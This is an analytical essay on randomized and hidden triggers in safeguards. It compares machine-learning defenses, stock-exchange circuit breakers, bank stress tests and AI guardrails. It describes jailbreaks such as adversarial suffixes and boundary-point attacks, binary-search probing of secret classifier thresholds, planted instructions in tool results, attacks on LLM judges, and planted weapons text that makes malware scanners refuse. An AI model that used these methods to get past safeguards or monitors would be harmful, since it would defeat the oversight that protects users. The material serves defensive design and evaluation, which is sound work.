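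Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argued in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that designers should avoid randomness where they can. They studied attacks that make tiny changes to small photographs to fool the programs that classify them. One popular defence makes 100 copies of the image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes a majority vote. Lucas and colleagues built a fixed version of this defence that used the same noise every time. When an attacker could resubmit an image, the random version became less accurate with each extra try, while the fixed version didn't. They call this the "nag factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in.

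They also tested whether randomness helped against an attacker who knows how the defence works and designs the image accordingly. For the voting defence, the random and fixed versions were about equally robust once the vote included five or more copies. A second defence gave nearly identical results with and without randomness. The third, which adds noise and then removes it with an image-generating model, did benefit from varied noise, but the variation didn't have to be unpredictable. It classified 88% of attacked images correctly with random noise, 67% with a single fixed pattern and 83% when it switched between two fixed patterns. With three patterns, it matched the random version.

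Voting does most of the work in the first defence, and it also weakens the nag factor. Suppose an attack fools each noisy copy 20% of the time:

| Copies in the vote | Attack passes on one try | Attack passes at least once in 20 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 99% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 70% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 21% |

With more copies, the outcome depends less on luck, so the random check starts to behave like a fixed one. The model also has to run 11 times for each decision. If the attack succeeds on more than half of the copies, extra votes help the attacker.

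The advice to avoid randomness may be too strong for commercial AI safeguards. Lucas and colleagues mostly had in mind attackers who can inspect the defence, and they cite work in which randomness helped against attackers who could only send queries and see the answers. Most people who attack a company's safeguards have only that limited access.

Researchers have since tried similar ideas on language models, mainly against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model do something it normally refuses. Some jailbreaks end in a string of odd characters that a program found by trial and error. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that changing a small share of these characters often cuts the jailbreak's success rate by more than a factor of ten. A defence called SmoothLLM uses this by randomly changing characters in several copies of the prompt, running the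 model on each and combining the results.

Random typos would probably protect a guardrail against nonsense strings that make it block everything, since those strings tend to stop working when a few characters change, but not against text that sets off a safety rule by its meaning. An invented court order, like those in the TabooRAG attack, would still be readable with a few wrong letters, and so would the request for a nuclear weapon in the GuardBreaker script.

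Newer defences change more than the spelling of a prompt. *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) looks at adding noise to both the prompt and the model's internal calculations, so that a jailbreak that had slipped past the model's own safeguards triggers them. It reports few false alarms and good results even against attackers who adapt to the defence. These results are encouraging, but they come from the defence's designers, and Lucas and colleagues note that many defences looked strong until somebody else wrote a better attack.

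*AlcaTRAz* (2026) drops the randomness and rewrites each prompt once, in a fixed way learned from training, which avoids running the model on many copies. Lucas and colleagues recommended something similar, since disturbing the attacker's text may be useful even when the disturbance is always the same. But because the rewrite is fixed, an attacker who can run the same program could search for text that survives it. *AlcaTRAz* also notes that most studies of such defences don't measure how the changes affect answers to harmless prompts. That is a serious gap for anyone who wants to use such a defence on computer code, where changing one character can produce a different program.

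### Auctions that end at a random moment

Stock exchanges use randomness to protect their auctions. On Deutsche Börse's Xetra market in Frankfurt, a large price move in an auction extends the period in which traders can enter, change and delete orders. After a minimum duration, this period ends at a random moment. If the price is still far outside the normal range, the period continues until exchange staff end it.

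The likely purpose is to stop traders from acting at the last second. Suppose a trader enters a large false order to buy, which raises the provisional price and attracts other buyers. If the auction always ends on the minute, the trader can cancel one second before and leave nobody time to react. If it ends at a random point in a 30-second window, a trader who keeps the order in for the first 10 seconds has a one-in-three chance of having to buy the shares. The trader can avoid that risk only by cancelling before the window opens, which gives everyone else up to 30 seconds to respond. As in the dodger's problem, the trader retreats to the early end of the range, with the auction's end as the threshold.

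Ending an auction at a random time gives less protection against someone who is willing to trade. A trader who wants to push the auction price down can enter a real sell order early and leave it there. Other traders can at least see the order and buy against it.

There isn't much evidence on how well random endings work. Zimmermann's results for German auctions concern the auctions as a whole, not how they end. Hong Kong's experience is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of random endings either. In March 2009, shares in the bank HSBC fell about 12% in the closing auction, and the exchange suspended these auctions later that month. When it brought them back in 2016, they ended at a random moment in the last two minutes. But it also added price limits and a period in which traders couldn't cancel orders, and either of those could have prevented a repeat without random endings.

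### Unequal treatment and errors that nobody can reproduce

With a threshold drawn at random between 8 and 12, a harmless user with a signal of 9 gets blocked a quarter of the time. Two harmless users who do the same thing can therefore be treated differently. Most people accept this for a bag search that takes a minute, but they would be less willing to accept it for a loan decision or a closed account. Random selection is fairer in one respect, because it gives officials less room to pick on people they dislike.

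Randomness also makes a rule harder to audit. If the thresholds for the US trading halts of March 2020 had been random, the people who checked those halts would also have needed a trustworthy record of each draw. Without such a record, an inspector could sell the week's schedule to fish vendors, or an exchange employee could end an auction at a convenient moment, and outsiders could not tell the result from chance.

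Testing a random check also takes longer than testing a fixed one, because each input has to be run many times instead of once. A tester would need roughly 200 runs of a single input to tell a 5% miss rate from a 10% one with reasonable confidence. Lucas and colleagues add that randomness can hide a weak defence, because an attack may fail in testing through bad luck or because the noise disrupts the program's search for weaknesses. They recommend that anyone who publishes a random defence also test a fixed version of it.

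For developers, the most annoying consequence of randomization may be errors they can't reproduce. If a guardrail blocks an agent's harmless action one day and allows it the next, a developer who investigates the complaint may find nothing wrong. Programs usually produce random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers, so a company that records the seed for each decision can replay the error exactly. It also has to protect its future seeds, because an attacker who obtains them can predict every draw.

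Unpredictability also takes staff time. Chile's fisheries service found the changing schedule harder to run because inspectors had to be on call for longer. People are bad at inventing random schedules, which is one reason the Los Angeles police wanted a program to do it. ARMOR lets officers override its choices when they have special information, but warns them if they are ruling out something it has rated important. If they overrode it every day, an attacker could learn their habits instead.

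## What secrecy achieves

A designer who doesn't want to randomize a trigger can keep the rule fixed and hide it. The designer can hide any of three things, which leak at very different speeds: that the trigger exists, the threshold at which it fires, or a key, which is a password-like value that the designer can replace at any time.

### Hidden triggers, hidden thresholds and keys

A hidden trigger can catch people who take no precautions. For example, a bank can add a fake customer to its records and raise an alarm whenever an employee looks that customer up. But an alarm that nobody has heard of doesn't deter anyone, and people can discover a trigger that visibly blocks something the first time it fires. A trigger stays hidden only if its response is also invisible, and then innocent users can't find out why the system is failing them. Researchers raised this kind of objection to Fable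 5's invisible safeguard.

The classic advice on secrecy comes from *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), in which the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures a full description of how it works. Only the key has to be secret, and it should be easy to change. Kerckhoffs's principle makes sense for an army because thousands of people use the same cipher and somebody will eventually lose a copy. The army can then choose a new key in minutes instead of spending years designing a new cipher.

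Keys are also much harder to guess than thresholds. An attacker needs about 500 guesses on average to find a key with 1,000 possible values, because each wrong guess rules out only one of them. Ten tests are enough to find a threshold with 1,000 possible positions, because each test shows whether the threshold is higher or lower and can rule out half of the remaining positions. Modern keys have so many possible values that guessing is hopeless.

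A designer can replace a random cryptographic key with an unrelated one, but a new rule for detecting malware will resemble the old rule because both have to react to malware. An attacker who knows what malware looks like already knows part of the rule. Kerckhoffs's principle therefore doesn't oblige anyone to publish a detection rule, but it does suggest that designers should expect attackers to learn the rule and count on secrecy only to slow them down.

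Some triggers can use a secret key. Anthropic published its test string, but giving each developer a private string would have been safer, because a leak would have affected only that developer until Anthropic issued a replacement.

### How fast a hidden threshold leaks

Suppose a filter scores items from 0 to 1,000 and blocks everything above a secret threshold of 637. An attacker who can submit an item with any score starts in the middle. An item at 500 passes, so the threshold must be higher. The filter then blocks an item at 750, passes one at 625 and blocks one at 687. Four answers have narrowed the range from 1,000 points to 62. After *n* answers, the attacker has narrowed it to

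1 / 2ⁿ

of its original width. Ten answers narrow it to 1/1,024, or about one point in 1,000.

This search relies on quick answers, because the attacker chooses each item after seeing what happened to the last one. If the filter reports its decisions once a day, the search takes ten days. An attacker in a hurry can send several evenly spaced items at once. With *k* items in each batch and *r* batches, they can divide the range into (*k* + 1)ʳ parts, so the number of items needed to find the threshold to within one point rises as the number of batches falls:

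| Batches | Items per batch | Items in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 2 | 31 | 62 |
| 1 | 999 | 999 |

Daily reports work well if the threshold also changes every day, because the attacker then gets only one batch per threshold. A service should notice 999 similar items in a batch. Daily reports do little if the threshold stays the same for years. Delay also suits some responses better than others. A company can wait a day before suspending an account, but an agent can't wait a day for permission to open a file.

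Coarse answers also slow an attacker down. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr et al., 2016) showed that exact scores can reveal an entire rule. For instance, a simple spam filter might give each of 1,000 words a weight, add the weights for the words in a message to a constant, and convert the total into a probability. Each exact probability gives the attacker one equation, so 1,001 well-chosen messages reveal all 1,000 weights and the constant. If the filter returns only "spam" or "not spam", copying it takes far more messages. But honest users also learn less from a bare refusal, and may not know what to change.

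Finally, a designer can penalize probing, but a few spare accounts remove most of the protection. Suppose the attacker loses an account each time the filter blocks an item. The ten-question search then loses about five accounts on average. An attacker with only one account to lose has to work up from the bottom one point at a time, which can take 999 items. With two accounts, they need at most 45 items. They start with steps of about 45 points, and when the filter blocks an item, they use the second account to search the last gap one point at a time. With three accounts, they need at most 19 items.

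Attackers usually can't see how an AI classifier scores their text, but they can learn from whether it flags each attempt. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes an automated attack that uses only this yes-or-no feedback. It produced jailbreaks that worked across many requests against Anthropic's classifiers, and it also got past the classifier that screens requests to OpenAI's GPT-5. The attack set off many flags along the way, so a company that looks for patterns across requests has a good chance of noticing it.

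Attackers can work out some secret thresholds without querying the system. The stop-loss orders Osler studied clustered just beyond round numbers, where any trader could have guessed they would be. People can also pool what they know. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) mentions a German project in which members of the public donated data to help work out a secret credit-scoring formula.

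### Frankfurt's hidden limits and Madrid's published ones

The stock exchanges in Frankfurt and Madrid interrupt trading in a share with a short auction when its price moves too far. For years, Madrid published the limits for each share while Frankfurt kept them secret. In *Managing Excess Volatility* (2017), Clapham, Gomber and colleagues compared the two exchanges, using the largest companies on each from January 2011 to September 2015. After excluding interruptions too close to another auction, they had 2,337 from Frankfurt and 934 from Madrid.

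In Frankfurt, prices varied 23% less in the 15 minutes after an interruption than in the 15 minutes before it, measured by the standard deviation of trade prices divided by the average price. In Madrid, they varied 20% less. But the number of shares that traders offered to buy and sell near the current price also fell, by 10% in Frankfurt and 19% in Madrid.

Clapham and colleagues then adjusted for other differences, including the length of the interruption, the width of the limits and the number of other shares interrupted that day. Publishing the limits had no statistically significant effect on how much an interruption calmed prices or on how many shares traders offered afterwards. Prices calmed more when interruptions were shorter and limits were narrower.

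One possible explanation is that professional traders already knew Frankfurt's limits. Clapham and colleagues had to estimate these limits for their own analysis, and used a simple method. They took the furthest the price had moved from the last auction price in the 15 minutes before each interruption. In Madrid, where they could check the results, over 81% of the estimates were within a quarter of a percentage point of the actual limit. In Frankfurt, 65% of the estimates were between 2.9% and 3.0%. Small investors rarely have such detailed trading data, so publishing the limits may mostly help them catch up with the professionals.

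The study doesn't show whether secrecy prevents manipulation. Exchanges that hide their limits generally say they want to stop traders from deliberately causing interruptions, but Clapham and colleagues measured only what happened to trading around interruptions. Deliberate interruptions could have been rarer in Frankfurt without affecting these results.

The finding about calming is also weaker than it sounds. Frankfurt's interruptions usually lasted a little over two minutes and Madrid's a little over five, with no overlap, so the analysis can hardly separate the effect of secrecy from that of length. The estimate is also imprecise. Over 15 minutes, the estimated effect of publishing the limits was about as large as the average fall in volatility, with a margin of error nearly twice its size. Publication may have made a considerable difference that a study of only two exchanges was too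 small to detect.

Frankfurt has since abandoned the secrecy. According to Deutsche Börse's *Protective Mechanisms*, the exchange now publishes the limits for each share in its reference data.

In 2025 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) proposed a compromise. Its draft rules would require exchanges to explain how their circuit breakers work, what happens when one fires and the minimum length of a halt. An exchange that rejects orders outside a price band would also have to publish the band. But exchanges wouldn't have to publish the thresholds for their trading halts, only report them to their national regulator every year.

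ESMA originally wanted exchanges to publish information on the triggering of their circuit breakers at least once a year. It dropped the proposal after several respondents objected. Some thought too much detail could help manipulators, and one warned that exchanges might adjust their breakers to fire less often, which would defeat the purpose.

### When secrecy hurts the decision-maker

Secrecy can backfire when honest people also need to know the rule. The lender in the earlier example wanted to approve everyone with a credit score of 60 or more, but set the cutoff at 70 because applicants would pay for up to 10 extra points at $100 each. This works if applicants know the cutoff. If the lender hides it, they have to guess:

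| Original score | Guess the cutoff is 68 | Know the cutoff is 70 | Guess the cutoff is 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| 62 | Pays $600, rejected | Pays $800, approved | Doesn't try, rejected |
| 67 | Pays $100, rejected | Pays $300, approved | Pays $600, approved |
| 71 | Approved | Approved | Pays $200, approved |

If everyone guesses the cutoff two points too low, the lender rejects all the deserving applicants who started between 60 and 70, because they stop just short of it. Guessing three points too high does less damage, because only applicants who started between 60 and 63 give up, though others raise their scores more than they needed to.

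Ghalme and colleagues call the resulting loss of accuracy the price of opacity. If *f* is the lender's rule and *f̂* is the applicants' guess at it, the price of opacity is

err(*f*, *f̂*) − err(*f*, *f*),

which is the lender's error rate when applicants respond to their guess, minus its error rate when they respond to the real rule.

They also prove a condition under which secrecy must increase the lender's error rate. Suppose the published rule gets 4% of applicants wrong, and hiding it changes the outcome for 12%. In their model, all of these applicants would be approved if the rule were published but are rejected when it is hidden. At most 4 of the 12 percentage points can be corrections, because the published rule made only that many mistakes. The other 8 or more are new mistakes, so the error rate rises to at least 8%. In general, secrecy hurts the lender whenever the share of outcomes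 it changes is more than twice the published rule's error rate.

Ghalme and colleagues tested the effect of keeping a lending rule secret, using 20,222 records from Prosper, a website where people lend to one another. Simulated applicants learned about the rule from other applicants' results. When they saw only a few results, secrecy raised the lender's error rate by about 9 percentage points, and about half of the deserving applicants missed out on a loan they would have got under a published rule. When each applicant saw 4,096 results, secrecy still raised the error rate by about 4 points. Applicants with few contacts on the site would probably do worst because they would have fewer results to learn from.

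The simulations assume that the lender raises its cutoff as if everybody knew the rule, but keeps the rule secret. A lender that could predict what applicants would guess could take those guesses into account when setting the cutoff. Secrecy can also lower the error rate by chance, if the people it misleads are mostly bad risks. "Deserving" here means that Prosper's own system gave the applicant a good risk score, not that the person repaid a loan.

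The argument matters most where honest people have to adjust to a rule. Programmers don't usually rewrite harmless code to get it past a malware scanner, so hiding the scanner's threshold does them little harm. But a biology student who keeps rewording a question that an AI safeguard has blocked is in much the same position as the loan applicants.

### Secret models in bank stress tests

Every year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimates how much large banks would lose in a hypothetical recession. The results help determine how much capital a bank must have to absorb losses. Suppose the Fed's model predicts a 3% loss on one kind of loan and 5% on another, but the true figures would be 6% and 5%. A bank that knows this can move $100 billion from the second kind to the first. This lowers its predicted loss by $2 billion but raises its true loss by $1 billion.

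In 2016 Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, defended keeping the Fed's stress-test models secret because "full disclosure would permit firms to game the system". Banks complained that they could prepare carefully for a test and still fail unexpectedly.

In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams (2020) present a theory that accounts for arguments both for and against secrecy. In their model, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows how the risky asset would perform in a crisis, while the regulator has only an imperfect estimate. The bank always prefers the risky asset, but society benefits from that choice only if the asset would perform well enough in a crisis. A bank that chooses the risky asset passes the test if the regulator's estimate is above a threshold. Otherwise, it must switch to the safe asset at a cost.

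Suppose the bank gains 4 if the risky asset passes and loses 6 if it fails. If the regulator reveals its estimate beforehand, the bank invests whenever it sees that the asset will pass, even if the bank knows the regulator has overrated a bad asset. If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the bank invests only if the chance of passing is above 60%. It then avoids a bad asset with a 30% chance of passing, but it also avoids a decent asset with a 55% chance, even though buying it would have benefited society.

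The regulator can fix this by making the secret test easier. If the chances of passing rise to 40% for the bad asset and 65% for the decent one, the bank buys only the decent one. Leitner and Williams prove that full secrecy always beats full disclosure in their model if the regulator can set the threshold freely.

Some disclosure can work better than full secrecy. If banks are very keen on risk, a secret test has to fail them very often to keep them cautious, so the regulator may do better by revealing a little, such as whether its estimate is high or low. If banks differ greatly but all face the same threshold, full disclosure can work better than full secrecy because no single threshold suits them all.

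This theory favours secrecy more than the work on loan applicants does, mainly because its assumptions differ. In Leitner and Williams's model, the bank knows something useful that the regulator doesn't, and fear of failing makes it act on that knowledge. The bank also can't learn the secret through repeated attempts. The loan applicants in Ghalme and colleagues' model have no such knowledge, and they can learn from thousands of earlier decisions.

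The Fed has moved steadily towards disclosure. It used to describe its stress test models only broadly, but from 2019 it published some equations and showed how the models treated hypothetical loan portfolios. In December 2024, opponents of the secrecy sued the Fed. In a statement quoted in Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*, the plaintiffs' side said the secret tests violated administrative law and due process, made capital requirements volatile and made credit more expensive.

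In October 2025 the Fed proposed to let the public comment on its stress test models, on any important changes to them and on each year's scenarios (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2025). The board approved the proposal by six votes to one. Banks welcomed the change, and critics feared it would invite gaming (GRIP, *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models*). The 2026 test mostly used the previous year's models while the Fed considered the comments (Federal Reserve, *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology*, 2026). The board adopted the final version on 30 September 2026, again by six votes to one. The Fed will also average each bank's results over two years, so that one unusual year has less effect (Campbell, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, 2026).

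Supporters of disclosure expect better models as well as fairer treatment. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, expects disclosure to improve market discipline, fairness and the test, according to Hintze (2026). Kupiec's *A regulatory stress test to-do list* uses data from the 2008 crisis to argue that outsiders can't check a secret model's accuracy, and that an inaccurate model could lead banks to put their resources in the wrong places.

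It is unclear from Leitner and Williams's theory whether the Fed should disclose its models. The Fed tests very different banks, which favours disclosure, but Leitner and Williams also warn that showing how the models treat sample portfolios could lead banks to hold similar assets. Publishing the full models could presumably have a stronger effect, and any mistake in them would then become a weakness that many banks share. It will take years to see whether banks shift towards loans whose risk the models underestimate.

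### What AI developers publish and withhold

AI developers face the same choice about their safeguards. They often say what a safeguard covers and how often it makes mistakes, but keep the classifier private. Anthropic has published error rates for Claude Code's auto mode and the exact number of blocked actions after which an agent is paused. Users need some of this information to understand why their work has stopped, and the error rates let customers decide whether the product is safe enough for them.

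Other developers reveal more about their safeguards. Meta lets anyone download Llama Guard, so companies can run and adapt it themselves. OpenAI's moderation service returns a score for each category of harmful content, which helps developers choose their own thresholds. Attackers can also practise on both tools. OpenAI warns developers that it will keep updating the underlying model and that they may need to adjust their thresholds. These updates also make attackers' measurements out of date.

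Anthropic hid the Fable 5 safeguard because it worried about probing, but developers also have other reasons for withholding details. When OpenAI released o1 in 2024, it hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage, user experience and the option of monitoring the reasoning. OpenAI wanted to leave the reasoning untrained so that a monitor could read something closer to the model's real thinking, but it didn't want to show users text that it hadn't trained to follow its policies. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of a company's secrecy protects the public rather than its business.

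Hiding a model's inner workings seems to help only a little if attackers can still query it. In Zhang, Xiong and Mao's experiments, attackers who could only query Llama Guard 3 did nearly as well as those who could inspect it.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a model protected by a new set of classifiers. It had described the method in a paper, but participants could test the classifiers only from the outside. Within about a week, four of the 339 participants had passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a jailbreak that worked on every level. The classifiers resisted nearly everyone even though the method was public, but the best attackers succeeded without access to the details kept private.

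### What outside evaluators lose

An evaluator who can't inspect a safeguard learns only how it handled the attacks they tried. If those attacks all failed, the safeguard may be strong, or the evaluator may have missed one that works. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine new defences for image classifiers and found that seven relied on making it hard for an attacker to calculate which changes to an image would fool the classifier. Once they understood how each defence did this, they designed attacks that broke six completely and one partly. Evaluators using only standard attacks could have concluded that these defences worked.

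Testing a safeguard from outside also looks like an attack, so the measures that slow attackers, such as vague refusals and closed accounts, slow honest evaluators just as much. A company can exempt evaluators it trusts, but then it chooses its own examiners. It could instead give the details to an independent body, as under ESMA's draft rules on halt thresholds. That body could check the safeguard without the details being published, though every additional person who knows them could leak them.

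### Attacks prepared on another model

Secrecy does little against an attacker who can develop the attack on another model. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of characters that made open models answer harmful requests. The strings also worked on most of the harmful requests the researchers sent to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, but on only about 2% of those sent to Anthropic's Claude 2. Both companies kept their models' inner workings secret, so secrecy can't explain the difference. Claude 2 may have differed more from the open models, or its training may have made it more resistant to such attacks.

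Secrecy is even less effective against planted text that triggers a safety rule by its meaning. A company can hide every detail of its weapons classifier, but everybody knows it must react to requests for weapons. Secrecy is similarly weak against TabooRAG, which exploits widely shared refusal criteria.

Hiding a threshold, like randomizing it, can make a cautious attacker who wants to avoid setting it off stay below the whole range of possible values, but it does little against text planted to set it off. If an attacker knows only that a filter's threshold is between 500 and 800, text that scores 950 will set it off wherever the threshold is and takes no more effort to write. In a market, overshooting the trigger costs money. If Phillips hadn't known where the 12.50 barrier was, he might have sold hundreds of millions of dollars more than he needed to, or given up too early.

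## Changing what happens after a trigger fires

Designers randomize or hide triggers to keep attackers from setting them off or dodging them. They can also accept that some attackers will succeed, and change the response so that those attackers gain less.

### After a refusal

Suppose a planted weapons request makes a company's language model refuse to check a malicious package. Cohen advises treating a refusal as a null result, meaning that the check has learned nothing about the file. The company's software should then send the file to other checks or to a person. Here is what happens to the same package in two pipelines:

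| Stage | A refusal counts as clean | A refusal counts as "not examined" |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Refuses, and the software records "no threat found" | Refuses, and the software records "not examined" |
| Static checks, which look for suspicious features without running the code | Don't run | Find a long disguised string and code that runs on installation |
| Sandbox, an isolated computer for running suspicious programs | Doesn't run | Shows the package trying to copy passwords |
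| Result | Programmers install the package | The software blocks the package and alerts the security team |

The extra checks take little computer time. If the company checks 10,000 packages a day, the model refuses 50 of them and each sandbox run takes five minutes, the refusals add about four hours of computer time a day. A sandbox can miss malware that waits before acting or detects the sandbox, so a person will still need to review a few files.

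A check can also fail to produce a proper result even if the model doesn't refuse. ESET mentions an npm package whose main file repeated one short phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill a model's context window before the model reached the malicious script. The model might then give a confident verdict on the harmless part. In *AI-Assisted Malware Analysis Tips*, Zeltser (2026) advises analysts to confirm that an AI agent covered everything they assigned and didn't report a tool that failed or timed out as having found nothing.

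When safeguards halt the agent, Zeltser suggests trying again, narrowing the request or joining the AI provider's program for security researchers. Removing comments from the code before the model reads it would be one way to narrow the request, since comments have no effect when the program runs. This would remove a weapons request planted in a comment, but an attacker could instead plant it in text that the program uses.

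Cohen also recommends counting an attempt to manipulate the scanner as evidence against the file. This is sensible, but it creates another trigger that someone can set off. If the company blocked every package containing text aimed at the scanner, a rival could get a harmless package blocked by contributing a comment with such text. Harmless files can also contain it because security teams keep samples to test their own scanners. It is safer to treat the text as a reason to inspect a file more closely than as proof that the file is malicious.

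Neither Cohen nor Zeltser measured how many companies count refusals as passes or how many infections their advice prevents. The case for following it is still strong, because doing so takes only some computer time and a little staff attention.

### Keeping inspected text apart from instructions

Cohen and Fetterman both say that a model should examine the contents of a suspicious file but never follow them as instructions. Developers usually try to do this by marking where the file begins and ends and telling the model not to obey anything inside.

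*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) measured how well models keep the two apart. It tested 32 setups, some of which were the same model with different reasoning settings. Each setup received ordinary tasks, such as summarizing emails, with a conflicting instruction planted in the material a tool returned. On average, the setups resisted the instruction 69.6% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every time, while one Qwen 3 model resisted only 5.4% of the time.

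The average obscures how poorly models resisted planted instructions to misreport what they had read. They resisted these only 45.4% of the time, compared with 80.3% for instructions to reveal private information. This matters for scanners because an attacker who wants malware declared clean needs the model to misreport what it read.

A detailed warning about the tool's output raised models' average resistance rate from 63.4% to 76.2%. But of two models that resisted about 31% of the time without a warning, Grok 4.20 rose to 88.9% and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite only to 35.2%. A developer therefore has to test a warning on the model that will receive it.

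Putting untrusted text in a separate channel can even make a model easier to fool. Developers can send text to a model as a system message, a user message or a tool result, and companies such as OpenAI train their models to give tool results the least authority. In *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, Gros and Gleave (2026) expected that presenting untrusted text as an imitation tool result would make a model safer. They tested seven models as judges of other models' answers, while an automated attacker searched for text that would win a good verdict without a good answer. The imitation tool result made the judge easier to fool in 29 of 60 comparisons and harder to fool in 1, with no clear difference in the rest.

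These are the attack's success rates against GPT-5.4 when it graded answers to maths problems:

| Where the model received the answer | No warning | Warning not to trust the answer |
|---|---|---|
| User message | 43% | 2% |
| Imitation tool result | 60% | 63% |

The difference between 43% and 60% could be chance, but the difference between 2% and 63% is far too large to be. Gros and Gleave suspect that models learn to trust tool results because tools often give correct information during training. The warning worked in the top row, but not for every model and task. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored answers from 1 to 10, the attack succeeded 80% of the time without the warning and 89% with it.

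*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) claims in its title that a developer's standing instructions change how readily a model refuses more than they change its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If that is right, a warning is also limited because it works partly like a stricter threshold, which reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

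The newest models probably do better than those in either study. Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model on an outside test of planted instructions, and OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says the company's latest models do so well on common tests that OpenAI trained an automated attacker to find remaining weaknesses. But a model that resists attacks in one setting can still be vulnerable in another. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in McCauley and colleagues' tests, and Anthropic's own figures, reported by VentureBeat, show that planted instructions failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, however, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of the attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the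 security company PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider.

There are theoretical reasons to doubt that training alone will solve the problem. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) considers a system that receives trusted and untrusted text in one stream and tells them apart only by their content. An attacker can write the same content as a trusted user, so in principle can forge any sign the system relies on. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) reaches a similar result and describes how to avoid the problem by processing trusted and untrusted text in separate parts that can exchange only limited kinds of information. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) suggests, among other things, having a program outside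 the model decide which text may authorize an action.

Even perfect separation would leave two gaps. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that false information can mislead an agent that never follows a planted instruction. For instance, a model can believe an invented court order without obeying anything. The other gap is text on forbidden subjects. McCauley and colleagues tested planted requests to refuse, but not text about weapons. According to Cohen, a guardrail evaluates the whole input at once, so a weapons request anywhere in the file can trigger it. To prevent this, a developer would have to tell the guardrail which text is under inspection and have it judge what the user wants done with that text.

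### Requiring two signals

A designer can also make a trigger wait for two signals. Suppose an attacker can falsely set off each of two monitors 30% of the time, and each monitor misses 10% of harmful items. If their errors are independent and both have to fire, the attacker sets off the trigger 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. But a harmful item gets through if either monitor misses it, which happens 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of the time. If only one monitor has to fire, the attacker sets off the trigger 51% of the time and 1% of harmful items get through.

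A third monitor can improve both figures. If any two of three monitors have to fire, false alarms succeed 21.6% of the time and misses fall to 2.8%, which is better than a single monitor on both counts. These gains shrink when the monitors make the same mistakes:

| How often the monitors behave identically | Both of two must fire | Either of two is enough | Two of three must fire |
|---|---|---|---|
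| Only by chance | 9% false, 19% missed | 51% false, 1% missed | 21.6% false, 2.8% missed |
| Always on half the items, by chance on the rest | 19.5% false, 14.5% missed | 40.5% false, 5.5% missed | 25.8% false, 6.4% missed |
| Always | 30% false, 10% missed | 30% false, 10% missed | 30% false, 10% missed |

A pair of language models may belong near the bottom of the table. In the TabooRAG experiments, documents prepared on one small model kept models built by other companies from giving most of their answers. A language model is better paired with a check that doesn't read text for its meaning, such as a sandbox, because a weapons request in a comment can't change what the package does when it runs.

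Two checks also stop being independent if one is given the other's answer. Zeltser recommends hiding earlier reports from an AI agent, because the agent may reuse their conclusions. Zeltser also recommends describing a file to the agent in neutral terms, because it may adopt the verdict that the wording implies.

Claude Code's auto mode blocks a flagged action only if a second stage also flags it. The second stage greatly reduced false alarms but let more dangerous actions through. Those results concern ordinary mistakes, and an attacker who writes text to trigger both stages would probably set them off together more often.

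The second signal can also be a later measurement of the first. Neil Phillips needed the dollar to fall below 12.50 rand for only a moment, and it rose again once the selling stopped. If the option had paid out only when the rate stayed below 12.50 for a full hour, Phillips would have had to keep selling throughout that hour to stop the rate from rising again. The drawback is that a genuine but brief fall wouldn't count either.

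### Responses between allowing and blocking

The choice between these rules depends partly on what the trigger does. If it only sends a file to a sandbox, one alarm can be enough, because a mistake wastes a few minutes. If it closes a customer's account, waiting for two makes sense. A graded response combines both by starting with something mild and becoming stricter as the evidence grows.

Each response leaves something for an attacker who sets it off:

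| Response | What the user keeps | What the attacker still gets |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Full service, but later | A delay for every action that sets off the trigger |
| Restrict permissions | Reading and advice | A halt to payments, messages or edits |
| Switch to a weaker model | An answer | A worse answer, perhaps from a model that is easier to manipulate |
| Refuse | Nothing | A halt to the whole task |

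If every suspicious action delays an agent by 10 seconds, an attacker who makes all of a task's 30 actions look suspicious adds five minutes. That is much less harmful than stopping the task, though it could matter to someone buying concert tickets. Restricting permissions works well against an attacker who wants to steal money through a hijacked agent, but does little against a competitor who just wants to keep a shopping agent from paying.

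When triggered, Claude Fable 5's safeguards switched to a weaker model, which was Claude Opus 4.8 when Fable 5 launched in June 2026. Anthropic reported how often this happened, but the frequency is a poor measure of the harm. A user with a simple biology question might not notice the difference, while someone with a hard research problem might get nothing useful.

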